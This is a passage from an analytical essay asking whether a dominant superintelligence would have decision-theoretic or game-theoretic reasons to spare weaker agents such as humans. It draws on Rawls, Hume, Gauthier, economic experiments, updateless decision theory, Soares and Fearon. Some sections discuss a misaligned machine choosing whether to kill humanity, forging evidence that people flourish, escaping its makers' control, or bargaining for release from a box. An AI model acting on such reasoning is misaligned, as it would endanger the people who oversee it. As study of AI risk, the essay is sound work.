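In the table, this rules out letting one party keep everything, because the party left with nothing would want to toss again. With the equal split, neither party would gain from another toss. Binmore therefore thought that Rawls's answer was roughly right for people who must enforce their own agreements, and that Harsanyi's was right where an outside power can enforce the result of the toss.

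The loser's request for another toss matters only if the loser can do something when the winner refuses. Among hunters who will need each other next week, the loser can stop sharing, but a helpless subordinate has no such option. Binmore also insisted that people can use fairness only to choose among equilibria. If the stronger party can take all 12 units and has nothing to fear afterwards, keeping everything is the only equilibrium, so role reversal cannot change the outcome.

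Binmore did not expect the device to keep correcting for differences in power, even between parties who do need each other. Using it requires a standard for comparing one party's gains with the other's. He argued that if people use the device repeatedly on the same problem, this standard will gradually adapt until the device gives the same result as ordinary bargaining and so loses its moral content.

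### Creatures who cannot make us feel their resentment

The main objection to using the veil on a dominant enforcer is that the enforcer knows its position. If it asks why it should choose as if it didn't, the natural answer is that its position is a matter of luck and gives it no special claim. That may be true, but it will move only an agent that already cares about being impartial. Rawls never claimed otherwise. He expected citizens to follow the principles because they have a sense of justice. (An agent that follows updateless decision theory may have another reason, which depends on how other agents respond to its policy.)

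In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were so weak in body and mind that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He wrote that "the laws of humanity" would bind us to treat them gently, but that, strictly speaking, we would be under no restraint of justice toward them, and they could have no rights or property against us. He described our dealings with them as command on one side and obedience on the other.

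Hume thought that justice exists because it is useful to people who are roughly equal in power. He imagines creatures who are subordinates in the strictest sense because they can *never* retaliate, which rules out a reversal like Callistus's. Only humanity protects them, by which he means a feeling for others, and a selfish agent lacks that feeling.

Among real cases, Hume says that humans plainly stand in this relation to animals. He says Europeans' superiority over the native peoples of America tempted them to imagine the same relation there, and they abandoned justice and even humanity in their treatment of them. Men in many countries had the strength to keep women in slavery, he adds, but women could usually break up the men's alliance and win a share of the rights of society. This last case shows that the weak may be safer than a comparison of strength suggests, if the strong are divided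 and some of them care about the weak.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tried to derive morality from mutual advantage. He argued that a rational agent benefits from becoming the kind of agent that keeps fair bargains with others of the same kind, because people can often tell who is trustworthy and refuse to deal with the rest.

Suppose a fair deal is worth 2 to each party, no deal is worth 1, and cheating a partner who keeps the bargain is worth 3. If partners detect a would-be cheat with probability r and refuse the deal, the cheat gets 3 − 2r on average. Someone whom partners recognize as reliable gets 2. So it is better to be reliable if partners detect cheats more than half the time.

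But a dominant enforcer can take the 3 without anyone agreeing to deal with it, even if its victims know exactly what it is like.

To keep force out of the bargain, Gauthier required that nobody start with what they had gained by coercing the other side. He tells a story about slave owners who realize that whips and guards are expensive. They propose to free their slaves, who will then serve voluntarily in return for a better life. Once free, the slaves see no reason to go on serving, because only the threat of force had made the terms attractive. Gauthier concluded that a bargain among free people will not last if one side enters it with gains from coercion.

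The story is a warning to owners who intend to stop using force. It gives a dominant enforcer that can coerce others easily no reason to stop. Gauthier acknowledged this when he wrote, "Among unequals, one party may benefit most by coercing the other". He accepted that animals and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit.

Many philosophers regard that consequence as a refutation. In *Theories of Justice* (1989), Brian Barry argued that just terms are those nobody could reasonably reject from an impartial standpoint, regardless of how much trouble they could make. He also criticized Rawls for following Hume in including rough equality of power, such that no one can dominate the rest, among the conditions that make justice possible and necessary. Barry's view would give the powerless full claims of justice. However, it relies on people wanting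 to behave justifiably, so it explains what a dominant enforcer *ought* to do without giving a selfish one a motive to do it.

Peter Vanderschraaf's *Justice as Mutual Advantage and the Vulnerable* (2011) replies by showing that self-interested people can sustain a convention of helping those who will never contribute anything, if members of the society who fail to help lose the benefits of cooperation. The vulnerable do not have to retaliate, because others do it for them. Such a convention would protect human beings from an AI that needs the cooperation of its equals, if those equals had adopted it, but an agent with no equals can ignore it.

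Human societies also have a simpler reason to protect children and people who are old, ill or disabled. Everyone has been a child, and anyone may become old, ill or disabled, so these protections are a form of insurance. A superintelligence will never become human, and Assadi and his critics disagree about whether insurance against its own obsolescence would also cover humans.

### What people do when their roles are uncertain

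In experiments, people are often more generous when they don't know which role they will have. Researchers usually test this with the *dictator game*, in which one person divides money or makes a similar choice and the other has to accept it.

In *The role of role uncertainty in modified dictator games*, Iriberri and Rey-Biel (2008) let people choose among a selfish action, a costly one that created a surplus by helping the other person, and a costly one that destroyed value. When people knew they were the dictator, 69% of choices were selfish. When everyone chose as a dictator and a draw later decided whose choice counted, 64% of choices were costly acts of help. The share of people whose choices were consistent with maximizing the combined payoff was 21% under certainty and 74% under uncertainty. Harmful choices fell from 11% to 1%.

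Being generous did not insure people against a bad draw. Someone drawn as the recipient gets what another person chooses to give, regardless of their own generosity, and someone drawn as the dictator loses money by being generous. A selfish player therefore does best by acting selfishly under either arrangement. Confusion doesn't seem to explain the result either. In a further treatment, people first took a comprehension test, which showed that 93% understood how the payments worked, and helping was still the most common choice.

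One likely explanation is that people find it easier to be generous when their decision may never take effect. Mesa-Vázquez, Rodriguez-Lara and Urbano (2021), in *Standard vs random dictator games*, asked 88 students in Seville to divide 10 euros at eleven different probabilities, from 0 to 100%, that their decision would count. The students gave less as the probability rose. They also gave less when the instructions stated the chance that their decision would count (3.69 euros on average) rather than the chance that it would not (4.89 euros). A dominant enforcer's decisions always count, so if it behaved like these students, it would be at its least generous.

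In a true veil experiment, the participant's own choice always takes effect, but the participant may turn out to be either the giver or the receiver. Hörisch ran one with 167 students at the University of Mannheim, using the 12 units described above. In one version, the students knew they held the units. In another, they decided on a transfer before learning whether they would give or receive it. A third version had the same uncertainty but involved nobody else, so giving units to the weaker position only insured the student against ending up there.

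| Average units the stronger position kept | Known position | Uncertain, nobody else affected | Uncertain, another person affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 11.24 | 9.28 | 9.19 |
| Women | 9.63 | 8.31 | 7.00 |

Among men, nearly all the extra giving behind the veil also appeared when nobody else could benefit from it. Among women, about half did, and the rest seems to reflect concern for the other person. Only 36 students played the version with known positions, so the first column is less certain than the others. Few people followed maximin, with about 9% of the men and 25% of the women choosing the equal split. Frignani and Ponti (2012), in *Risk versus Social Preferences under the Veil of Ignorance*, compared similar situations and concluded that risk aversion was enough to explain people's choices behind the veil.

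These results suggest that much of the veil's effect on people comes from prudence. That helps the argument where the uncertainty is real, but it means much of the effect should disappear once people know their position.

### Knowing that one will play both roles

If the prospect of changing places makes people kinder, the effect should be strongest when they are certain to play both roles. Burks, Carpenter and Verhoogen (2003), in *Playing both roles in the trust game*, expected people who played both roles to be kinder, but found that they were less kind.

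In a trust game, a sender with 10 dollars decides how much to pass to a stranger. The experimenters triple that sum, and the stranger decides how much, if any, to return. The 130 participants, all students at Middlebury College, each played one of three versions. Some played only one role. Others played both roles, with different partners, but learned this only after sending their money. The rest knew from the start that they would play both.

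| | One role | Both roles, told later | Both roles, told in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sent | $6.50 | $6.52 | $4.73 |
| Average share returned | 40% | 25% | 14% |
| Return on each dollar sent | $1.31 | $0.75 | $0.51 |

Almost everyone who knew in advance that they would play both roles kept all the money they received as returners, although they had just been senders and had depended on someone else's honesty. Burks and colleagues suggest that people felt less responsible for their partners because their partners would also have a second chance to make money. They add that playing both roles may have made the game feel like a competition, in which sending little seems fair.

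The game gave selfish players no reason to be kind. Each person had a different partner in each role and all decisions were anonymous, so nobody could earn better treatment by treating someone else well, and Δ was zero. The experiment therefore tests whether experiencing both positions is enough by itself to make people treat others better. Here it made them treat others worse.

Earlier experiments with other games gave mixed results. Burks and colleagues cite one in which playing both roles increased trust and trustworthiness. In a bargaining experiment that Binmore and others published in 1985, people who had moved second and then moved first acted more like the calculating players of game theory. Two studies of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can reject it, found that people who played both roles demanded more for themselves, but a survey of such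 experiments found that they demanded less. Playing the weaker role evidently makes some people more sympathetic, while others learn how much they can take without resistance.

### After the veil lifts

A dominant enforcer that knows its position could still be influenced by having once reasoned as if it didn't know it. Two groups of researchers have looked for this effect in people.

Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, had participants reason through a dilemma behind an imagined veil and then decide an ordinary version of it. One decision was which of two charities that treat blindness should receive a real $200 donation. According to Marketplace's *Want to be fair?* (2020), the veil group first imagined having a one in three chance of being an American whom the money would help and a two in three chance of being an Indian whom it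 would help. These participants were more likely than others to choose the Indian charity. Huang and colleagues found that perspective-taking alone could not explain their results, which supports distinguishing between imagining other people's positions and choosing impartially.

However, the donors were not competing with the patients, so their decision did not test whether a powerful party would give up something it wanted. The reasoning favoured the Indian patients because a donor who imagined being one of the patients had two chances in three of being Indian. If the odds had been reversed, it would have favoured the Americans.

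Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested self-interest more directly. In five online studies with 2,508 participants, each person joined a group gathering wood from trees, where some positions were much more productive than others. The other members were really bots. Each participant chose a principle for an AI assistant to follow, either helping the worst-placed members or maximizing the group's total harvest by helping the best-placed. Only some participants knew their own position when they chose.

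In the two largest studies, with about 890 participants each, the odds of choosing to help the worst-placed were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high behind the veil. Two smaller studies also found an effect, even though participants in one of them knew the others were bots. The fifth study replaced the descriptions of the principles with "Principle A" and "Principle B", and the effect was no longer statistically significant. That study had only 235 participants, but words like "disadvantaged" may have caused part of the effect in the other studies.

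The researchers then gave people new positions and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the worst-placed now stood to lose by that choice. Among them, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their position when they first chose.

So people can stick to a choice made in ignorance after they learn their position, at least for a few minutes and at low stakes. Weidinger and colleagues attribute this to fairness. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitude to risk accounted for 6.5%. This seems to conflict with Hörisch's results for men. But people gave their explanations after choosing, and someone who has just voted to help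 the disadvantaged will naturally call the choice fair, whatever their motive was. If fairness does explain why people stuck to their choice, the finding is encouraging about people but gives little reason to expect the same of an agent that doesn't care about fairness.

### Agreements before anyone has won

Parties sometimes really don't know which position they will end up in, for instance before a contest for power. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that rivals could use this uncertainty to reach a deal. The United States and China might agree now that whichever of them first builds superintelligence will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each should prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources to a 20% chance of everything. Once one side has won, it no longer has any incentive to share.

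How much the weaker side can get depends on how uncertain the contest still is. If each side values resources by their square root, as in the earlier example, a quarter of everything is half as good as all of it. A side with an 80% chance of winning everything should accept any guaranteed share above 64% (the square of 80%), and its rival should accept any share above 4%.

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Least it would accept | Least the weaker side would accept | Most the weaker side could get |
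|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 36% |
| 95% | 90.25% | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 99% | 98.01% | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A deal becomes harder to reach well before the contest is over. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the same problem arises within countries. Nearly everyone in the United States might now agree that no tiny group should be able to seize control of the government, but as it becomes clearer who could gain such power from AI, those people will work harder to keep and extend it.

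These figures assume that each extra share of resources is worth less to an agent than the last. That might not be true of an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. If it values the second half of the universe as much as the first, a sure 20% is as good to it as a 20% chance of everything, so it gains nothing from this kind of insurance. It would need some other reason to agree, such as avoiding a destructive contest.

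The parties to a deal must also bind themselves in a way that still works once one of them is dominant, because a winner that can impose its terms on everyone can also break the agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that this is very hard and suggest that AI might help, for example by making treaties easier to enforce. Rivals could try to build the agreement into the systems that will later hold the power, but each would have to be able to check what the others had built.

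The rivals, like the politicians who set up constitutional courts, have a selfish reason to protect only those who might otherwise win. A country with no chance of building superintelligence has nothing to offer in this bargain. Humans could make a similar bargain with an AI that might someday overpower them, but only while the AI still has a real chance of failing.

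## When similar agents choose alike

A winner that can break any agreement may still have a selfish reason for restraint if agents stronger than itself think the way it does. Its treatment of the weak would then be evidence of how those stronger agents would treat it, even if nobody watched it, remembered what it did or enforced a rule. In the basic inequality, Δ would be above zero only because similar agents make similar choices.

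### From twins to strangers

The simplest case is the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which the players are exact copies of each other, in identical rooms with identical information. Neither can influence the other, but if their minds work deterministically, they will choose alike. Each is therefore choosing between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, which is worse for both.

In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter extended this reasoning from copies to people who know that they are all rational, and called it superrationality. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld 2017) gives a simplified version of his example. Twenty people each get a letter asking for a reply of C or D. A reply of C gives each of the other nineteen $2, and a reply of D gives the sender $5. Everyone gets $38 if all reply C and $5 if all reply D, but any one person gains $5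 by switching to D. Hofstadter argued that if reason leads one rational person to an answer, it leads them all there. They work out the answer rather than choose it, as schoolchildren do when they divide 507 by 13.

When Hofstadter tried a similar game on twenty friends and colleagues, fourteen defected. Anyone who could have predicted that would have had no reason to cooperate. Oesterheld makes this point with a postal worker who can guess people's replies almost perfectly and tells each participant what the others will do. Once participants know that, their own choice is no longer evidence of what the others will do, and defecting is better even if everyone else will cooperate. A superintelligence might be able to make such predictions itself, and the better it can predict other agents directly, the less it learns about them from its own choices.

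Gary Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006) calls this kind of cooperation "subjunctive reciprocity". Drescher noticed that the agent one helps does not have to be the one whose help one needs. A selfish agent normally asks what it would gain from an action. If similar agents choose alike, it also has a reason to ask whether it would want others to treat it the same way.

Oesterheld develops this with people in a long line. Each can either give $5 to the next person or keep $2, and nobody knows their position in the line. No one can repay the person before them, but if they all think alike, someone who gives should expect the person before them to have given too. Oesterheld applies this to a civilization that discovers a much more primitive one with very weak defences. Advisers to the more advanced civilization's leader recommend destroying the primitive one and taking its resources. The leader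 should refuse if the choices of even stronger civilizations are closely enough correlated with the leader's own.

However, cooperation breaks down if people learn their place in the line, as it does in the chain model. Here the breakdown starts with the first person, who has no reason to give because nobody comes before them. Oesterheld suggests that civilizations might hide from each other partly to prevent this, since none could then find out that it was the strongest. The other remedy is for agents to be updateless, which means following the policy that would have been best before they knew their place.

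### One choice under three theories

A small example shows how much the strong agent's choice depends on its decision theory. A coin toss will make one of two agents strong and the other weak. Restraint by the strong agent lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the weak agent's by 2. If both agents always adopt the same policy, then before the toss, restraint has an expected value of ½ × (−1) + ½ × 2 = +0.5 for each of them, and taking has an expected value of 0. After the toss, one agent learns that it is strong.

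If it is a causal reasoner, it refuses to show restraint. Restraint would cost it 1 and cause nothing that benefits it.

An evidential reasoner treats its own choice as evidence of what similar agents would choose. It has already won this toss, so it gains nothing from learning that the other agent would have spared it. Restraint can benefit it only if it may still be the weaker agent in some other encounter. If the chance of that is p, the expected net gain from restraint is 2pΔ − 1, where Δ is how much its own restraint raises the probability that the stronger agent will spare it. As in the chain model, an agent that is certain to meet a stronger one should therefore show restraint if Δ is above 50 percentage points. This condition is met, for example, if the stronger agent makes the same choice as the weaker one more than 75% of the time, whichever choice that is.

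An updateless reasoner may show restraint even if it is certain that it will never be weak, because it judges the policy as if the toss had not yet happened. But the policy is worth +0.5 only if the two agents always match. If they don't, it is worth Δ − 0.5, so an updateless agent also refuses to show restraint when Δ is below 50 percentage points.

| An agent that has learned it is strong | Δ = 100% | Δ = 60% | Δ = 20% |
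|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Evidential, certain never to be weak | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Evidential, certain to meet a superior | +1 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| Updateless | +0.5 | +0.1 | −0.3 |

So updateless reasoning solves the problem of the agent that knows it is on top, but it doesn't make the correlation any stronger.

The calculation changes for an agent with an impersonal goal, such as having as many paperclips as possible anywhere. Suppose a vast universe contains a thousand such paperclip makers, half of them strong and half at the mercy of agents with other goals. One strong paperclip maker loses 1 by showing restraint, but its choice makes every other strong agent, whatever its goal, one percentage point more likely to do the same. The 500 weak paperclip makers together gain about 10 and the other strong ones lose about 5, so after subtracting the first one's loss, the total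 is about 4 better than before. Oesterheld relies on the same kind of arithmetic. If a billion agents each become one percentage point more likely to cooperate, about ten million more of them will. The argument requires that the distant agents exist and that the agent cares what happens where they are, so it gives no reason for restraint to an agent that only wants to survive.

Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should reason in either of these ways. The standard test is Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it expected the player to leave the second box. In a survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30% of professional philosophers would take both boxes and about 20% would take one. *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) criticizes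 functional decision theory, a relative of the updateless theory under which an agent chooses as if deciding for every copy of its decision procedure. The paper discusses a version of the problem in which the player can see inside both boxes. It argues that taking both is rational because doing so guarantees $1,000 more, though it accepts that people who take one box usually leave richer. A dominant enforcer that can see it is dominant resembles a player who can see the million.

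A machine's training might not favour these theories either. DiGiovanni (2023) argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that a causal reasoner can get most of their benefits by committing in advance whenever others will see the commitment and respond to it. He also cites work in which some reward-based training methods produce agents that choose causally in problems like Newcomb's.

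### Would a superintelligence spare its makers?

Some recent writers on AI have applied these theories to a misaligned superintelligence deciding whether to keep humanity alive. On their account, a causal reasoner would spare people only while they were useful, or while sparing them helped it avoid retaliation or gain partners. An evidential reasoner might or might not spare them. A functional or updateless reasoner would have the strongest motive to do so, because its decision would determine how similar machines elsewhere treat the species that built them.

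That last step has a gap, because how other machines treat *their* makers matters to a selfish machine only if it gains something from it. A stronger alien machine could be devoted to its own makers and still destroy every foreign machine it met. The rule "spare your makers" protects a machine that will itself build a successor. To be safe from strangers, the machine needs them to follow the wider rule "spare the weak", and its own choice to keep humans alive is less direct evidence that they do.

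The same writers worry that a machine could kill everyone and forge evidence that people were flourishing. This is a serious problem if the machine holds back in order to impress an observer. But Oesterheld points out that forgery doesn't help if the machine holds back because its choices correlate with those of similar agents, since an agent that only pretends to cooperate should expect similar agents to be pretending too.

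### Which agents are similar enough

An agent that acts for a particular reason learns nothing from doing so about agents to whom the reason does not apply. Someone who bandages an arm to stop it bleeding, for example, has no reason to expect uninjured people to bandage theirs. Oesterheld makes this point with a similar example. So a superintelligence that spares people because it fears a stronger agent learns something about other agents with the same fear, but little about an agent that fears nobody. The agents whose mercy it might need are stronger than it is, and therefore more likely to fear nobody. Their choices will still be correlated with its own if they are also unsure of their rank, or if they are updateless and choose without regard to it.

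Agents can also accept the same decision theory and still choose differently. DiGiovanni notes that they may model the problem differently, notice different evidence or take different shortcuts in their calculations. He is writing about bargaining between AIs, where an agent that expects its opponent to give way has an incentive to make its demands independently of the opponent's. A strong agent might similarly want to break the correlation, so that it could take freely while others stayed merciful. Oesterheld answers that similar agents would have the same idea, so an agent that breaks away should expect them to break away as well, but this answer works only if the agents were already similar.

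Oesterheld thinks these correlations are usually too weak to matter between people on Earth, though two AIs explicitly built on the same decision theory might match each other more closely. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group, has supported some of the later work. CLR's *Overview* of the field includes a piece called *Are our choices analogous to AIs' choices?*, but says the subject is not currently one of CLR's priorities. Nobody has measured a value of Δ to use in the example above.

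Even a high correlation may not protect humans. An agent called Dennis cannot profit from the rule "cooperate with everyone, but let Dennis defect", because an agent called Dana would then make an exception for herself. But Oesterheld finds that agents can safely exclude those that do not cooperate superrationally, because every agent that does knows the exclusion will never apply to it.

A superintelligence could adopt the policy "spare everyone weaker" or the policy "spare weaker agents that reason as I do". If it later comes under the power of a stronger agent of its own kind, both policies protect it equally well. The second also lets it keep the resources it would give up to spare most people, because most people do not reason superrationally, as Hofstadter found out from his friends.

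People might still benefit from the machine's uncertainty about which agents a superior would include. Reasoning of this kind comes in degrees, and a machine that considers itself sophisticated may seem to a much more advanced agent not to reason this way at all. Oesterheld warns that excluding anyone who does reason this way is risky, because an agent that looks for self-serving rules should expect stronger agents to do the same. A machine that fears exclusion therefore has some reason to set its own standard low. How low depends on what it can guess about its superiors, and it may reasonably guess that their standard would include it but exclude people.

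### Whether ruthlessness could be correlated too

Correlation alone does not favour kindness. If agents that take from weaker ones tend to grow faster, an evidential reasoner might welcome its own ruthlessness as a sign that it is one of the faster-growing agents.

A calculation shows how this could reverse the result. Suppose again that a machine loses 1 by showing restraint, and that it loses 2 if a superior treats it badly. It thinks it has a 70% chance of meeting a superior, which will spare it with a probability of 90% if it has shown restraint and 10% if it has taken. Its expected loss is 1.14 with restraint and 1.26 without, so it shows restraint. But if deciding to take lowered its estimate of the chance of meeting a superior to 60%, its expected loss from taking would fall to 1.08, and taking would become the better choice.

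This reasoning looks like a mistake that critics often attribute to evidential decision theory. In one well-known example, a gene makes people want to chew gum and also gives them throat abscesses, while the gum itself gives some protection. Refusing the gum would be evidence that a person lacks the gene, but it would not change their genes. A person who already knows how strong their craving is learns nothing more about the gene from the decision. Similarly, a machine that has measured its own strength learns nothing more about it by destroying a weaker civilization. The case for ruthlessness is therefore strongest for a machine that is unsure of its own strength.

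DiGiovanni uses the same kind of self-knowledge to explain away most supposed everyday examples of superrational influence. Oesterheld's own response to the gum example is that the correlation between similar decision procedures doesn't depend on a shared gene or other common cause. If a procedure yields restraint in one place, it must logically yield restraint wherever else it runs on the same problem. This argument is convincing for near copies, but for agents that merely resemble each other, it is much harder to say how much of the correlation remains once each knows its own inclinations.

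Oesterheld thinks it would be rare for two agents to be reliable opposites, where one's kindness is evidence of the other's cruelty. On learning that a randomly chosen agent cooperates, most people would raise their estimate of how many others do. Nor could every agent be the opposite of every other, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always agree.

### Norms that distant civilizations might share

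The AI researcher Andrew Critch expects correlated reasoning to produce general norms more than particular bargains. In *acausal normalcy* (2023), he argues that civilizations that never meet could each work out what most of the others would agree to, much as moral philosophers have long tried to do. Stories about such agreements often have each civilization simulate the other, but then the simulation would have to contain a simulation of the simulator, and so on forever.

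Critch replies that agents can reason about each other without simulating each other, using a result called Payor's lemma. Let x be the statement that everyone keeps a certain norm. Suppose the agents are disposed so that if it is provable that "x is true if x is provable", then x is true. There is then a short proof that they keep the norm.

1. If x is true, then "x is true if x is provable" is also true.
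2. So if x is provable, that longer statement is provable as well.
3. By the assumption, it follows that x is true if x is provable.
4. Steps 1 to 3 prove this, so it is provable.
5. By the assumption again, x is true.

The lemma shows that agents willing to cooperate on such a condition can do so without an endless regress. It doesn't give them a reason to be willing, and a dominant enforcer that prefers to take can decline to adopt the condition.

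Critch's best guess is that these norms include respect for boundaries, such as a person's skin, a family's fence, a company's bank account or a national border. Outsiders would need consent to cross them. Likewise, aliens should get our consent in some form before visiting Earth. A superintelligence that followed this norm toward humans would show restraint, but not necessarily benevolence.

But Critch strongly suspects that such norms are not compelling enough for AIs to discover and obey them automatically, and he says they do not solve the problem of AI safety. Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, questioned whether norms would emerge, since civilizations might instead merge their goals into one. Critch answered that they would need norms to merge safely, for instance to stop participants from exaggerating their preferences to get a larger share. Dai's other doubt,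 which is harder to answer, is that if most civilizations at our stage lose control of their machines, most of the participants may be machines that escaped control. These machines might well respect each other's boundaries even though many of them would exist only because they had ignored the boundaries of their makers.

### Agents with nothing to offer

In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares (2022) argues against the idea that a machine using one of these theories would be generous. In a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, such a machine defects, because the rock's move does not depend on the machine's. These agents cooperate when it gets them more of what they want, and not, as Soares puts it, "because they like cooperating".

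Soares thinks humans who build a superintelligence are too much like the rock. If they have one locked in a box and think there is a 50% chance that it would give them half the universe in return for its release, they expect a quarter of the universe on average. That seems better than waiting for a worse machine, so they let it out. But they would also have released a treacherous machine that looked the same to them, so this one loses nothing by refusing to share. For a bargain to work, the humans must be able to tell from the machine's design whether it will keep its side, and release it only if it will. Soares adds that people who understood minds that well could probably build a machine that wanted to treat them well in the first place.

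This defeats the hope of a trade between humans and the machine, but Drescher and Oesterheld do not need humans to offer anything, because in their version the benefit comes from stronger third parties. Soares considers that possibility too, with an example in which 10% of the players are rocks and 90% are agents that cooperate only with those who would also cooperate with a rock. The machine would then spare the rock, which is the same idea as vertical reciprocity. Soares doubts that the universe is like that. He also weights agents by how much they could offer, since a machine that gives up half of its resources must expect cooperative third parties to make up the difference.

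One reader replied that giving up half the universe is the wrong test, because a misaligned machine might still spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on people. Soares thinks it could refuse even a single star system. It would need to be extremely sure that humans had not made its release depend on its conduct, but he compares the evidence required to only about 75 coin tosses. That is a reasonable answer about trade with humans, but it is weaker against the version with third parties, where the argument is much easier to satisfy if the superior gives up less. If restraint means giving up a millionth of what a superior could take, p × Δ only has to exceed one in a million. Soares would then ask why distant agents should reward kindness to humans more than anything else they might want, such as giant gold obelisks.

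Another reader suggested that the distant agents could be people in other branches of history. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, there may be branches in which humanity did build a friendly machine, and people there could make some paperclips in exchange for mercy to the people here. Soares answered that they would not know which of many strange goals to serve, and could get more of what they wanted by using the resources for themselves. He allowed that they might secure an asteroid for humans in many places, but thought this was doubtful.

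Dai raised a different objection, based on an old argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a colleague of Soares who helped develop functional decision theory. Yudkowsky had argued that clever players should cooperate even with players who cannot fully predict them. This seemed to imply that people could cooperate with a superintelligence by building it, and that it would cooperate by treating them well. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant players who could still simulate the clever ones faithfully in most respects, not players as limited as humans. Another participant made Soares's point about the rock, that people's decision to build an AI does not depend on how it will behave.

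### Uncertainty about which agent one is

The AI researcher Richard Ngo saw one remaining way for decision theory to support good treatment. A fully developed updateless theory might tell an agent to judge policies from a point before it knew which agent it would be. If it could as easily have been a human as a machine, it would have a selfish reason to choose a policy that was good for both. This is similar to choosing from behind Harsanyi's veil of ignorance.

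One critic replied that no agent would gain by adopting this policy. By the time a machine can redesign its own reasoning, it probably knows what it wants. If it wants paperclips, judging policies as if it might have wanted something else will on average produce fewer paperclips. The coin toss in the earlier example is different because an agent that did not yet know the result would want to commit in order to serve its actual goals. The critic added that similar agents could already cooperate through the ordinary correlation between their choices, without pretending not to know their values.

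Ngo agreed that his route was unlikely but called it the most plausible one he could see. He also quoted a passage about how far back an agent should go in setting aside what it knows. It might return to what it knew a few years ago, to a time before it knew its own values, or even to ignorance of basic arithmetic. A machine that goes back only a few years may not reach a point where it was unsure whether it was a human or a machine, so it would be in the same position as an ordinary updateless agent.

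### Players who ask what if everyone did it

Some economists have formalised similar reasoning in models named after Immanuel Kant. In ordinary game theory, each player considers what would happen if they alone changed their behaviour, whereas John Roemer has each player consider what would happen if everyone changed in the same way. In his *Kantian equilibrium*, no player would want everyone to scale their actions up or down by the same factor. For example, if fishers who share a lake would each like everyone to fish 10% less, they are fishing too much.

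Roemer's model starts with a group of Kantian players, who cooperate because they see the problem as shared and trust enough of the others to do the same. Each fisher can fish less, but a helpless subordinate has no corresponding action to take. Asking "what if everyone did this?" gives a dominant enforcer a selfish reason to stop only if "everyone" includes agents who could do the same to it.

In *Homo Moralis* (2013), Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull tried to explain where such players might come from. They describe a player who gives a weight of 1 − κ (kappa) to their own payoff and a weight of κ to the payoff they would get if the other player acted as they do. At κ = 0 the player is purely selfish, and at κ = 1 purely Kantian. In the coin-toss example, taking yields 0.5 more on average than restraint, whatever the other player does, but mutual restraint yields 0.5 more than mutual taking.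 The player therefore chooses restraint if κ is above one half, the same threshold as for the updateless agent.

Alger and Weibull find that evolution favours a κ equal to the population's *assortativity*, which measures how much more likely players are to meet their own type than by chance. If players meet at random, assortativity is zero and evolution favours selfishness. Between full siblings it is one half, so even siblings would only just break even in the coin-toss example. Restraint does better when kind agents mostly meet other kind agents, because fewer of its benefits then go to agents who take.

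It is hard to see why encounters between a superintelligence and weaker agents would be sorted in this way. The first superintelligence on Earth will meet humans whatever its character, and any stronger alien machine it meets later will have developed separately on another planet. Assortativity could be high among machines copied from one original, which would favour restraint among the copies. But the model also depends on many generations in which more successful agents leave more descendants. A machine that took over the world in its first generation would not have gone through that process.

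## Why the same uncertainty can favour attack

An agent that fears a power reversal can disarm, confine or destroy whoever might displace it. If doing so serves it better than restraint, premise 4 of the argument fails. The weaker agent's natural defence is to promise to be kind if it ever comes to power. Political scientists who study preventive war, in which a declining power attacks a rising one before losing its advantage, have explained why such promises fail even when both sides would gain from them.

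### A promise that the rising side cannot make

War destroys things the two sides could have divided, so there is usually some division both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational leaders fight anyway. One of his answers is the *commitment problem*, in which each side knows of a deal that would suit both but cannot trust the other to keep it.

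Suppose a ruling side has a 70% chance of winning a war today, but only a 30% chance from the next period on. The prize is worth 1 per period, or 20 in total at a discount factor of 0.95, and each side would lose 2 by fighting. Fighting today is worth 0.7 × 20 − 2 = 12 to the ruling side. If it waits, the most its rival can give it now is the whole prize for one period, worth 1. After that, the rival will offer only enough to prevent a war. A later war would be worth 0.3 × 20 − 2 = 4 to the ruling side, so it will get 4, or 3.8 in today's terms. Waiting is therefore worth at most 4.8, so the ruling side attacks.

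Both would do better if the rival could bind itself to leave the ruling side 65% in every period. That would be worth 13 to the ruling side and 7 to the rival, which can expect only 4 from a war today. But the ruling side knows that once the rival is stronger, it can get 16 by breaking the deal.

In Fearon's general version, the declining side attacks if

**δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²**

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising side's chances of winning now and later, and c is what war costs the declining side. In the example, the left side is 0.365 and the right side is 0.005.

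Nobody in this model is malicious or mistaken about the other's motives. Fearon stresses that the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept, rather than a later attack. The prospect of dealing with each other for a long time doesn't help either. Fearon compares the parties to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Tit for tat protects neither of them, because whoever is killed cannot retaliate.

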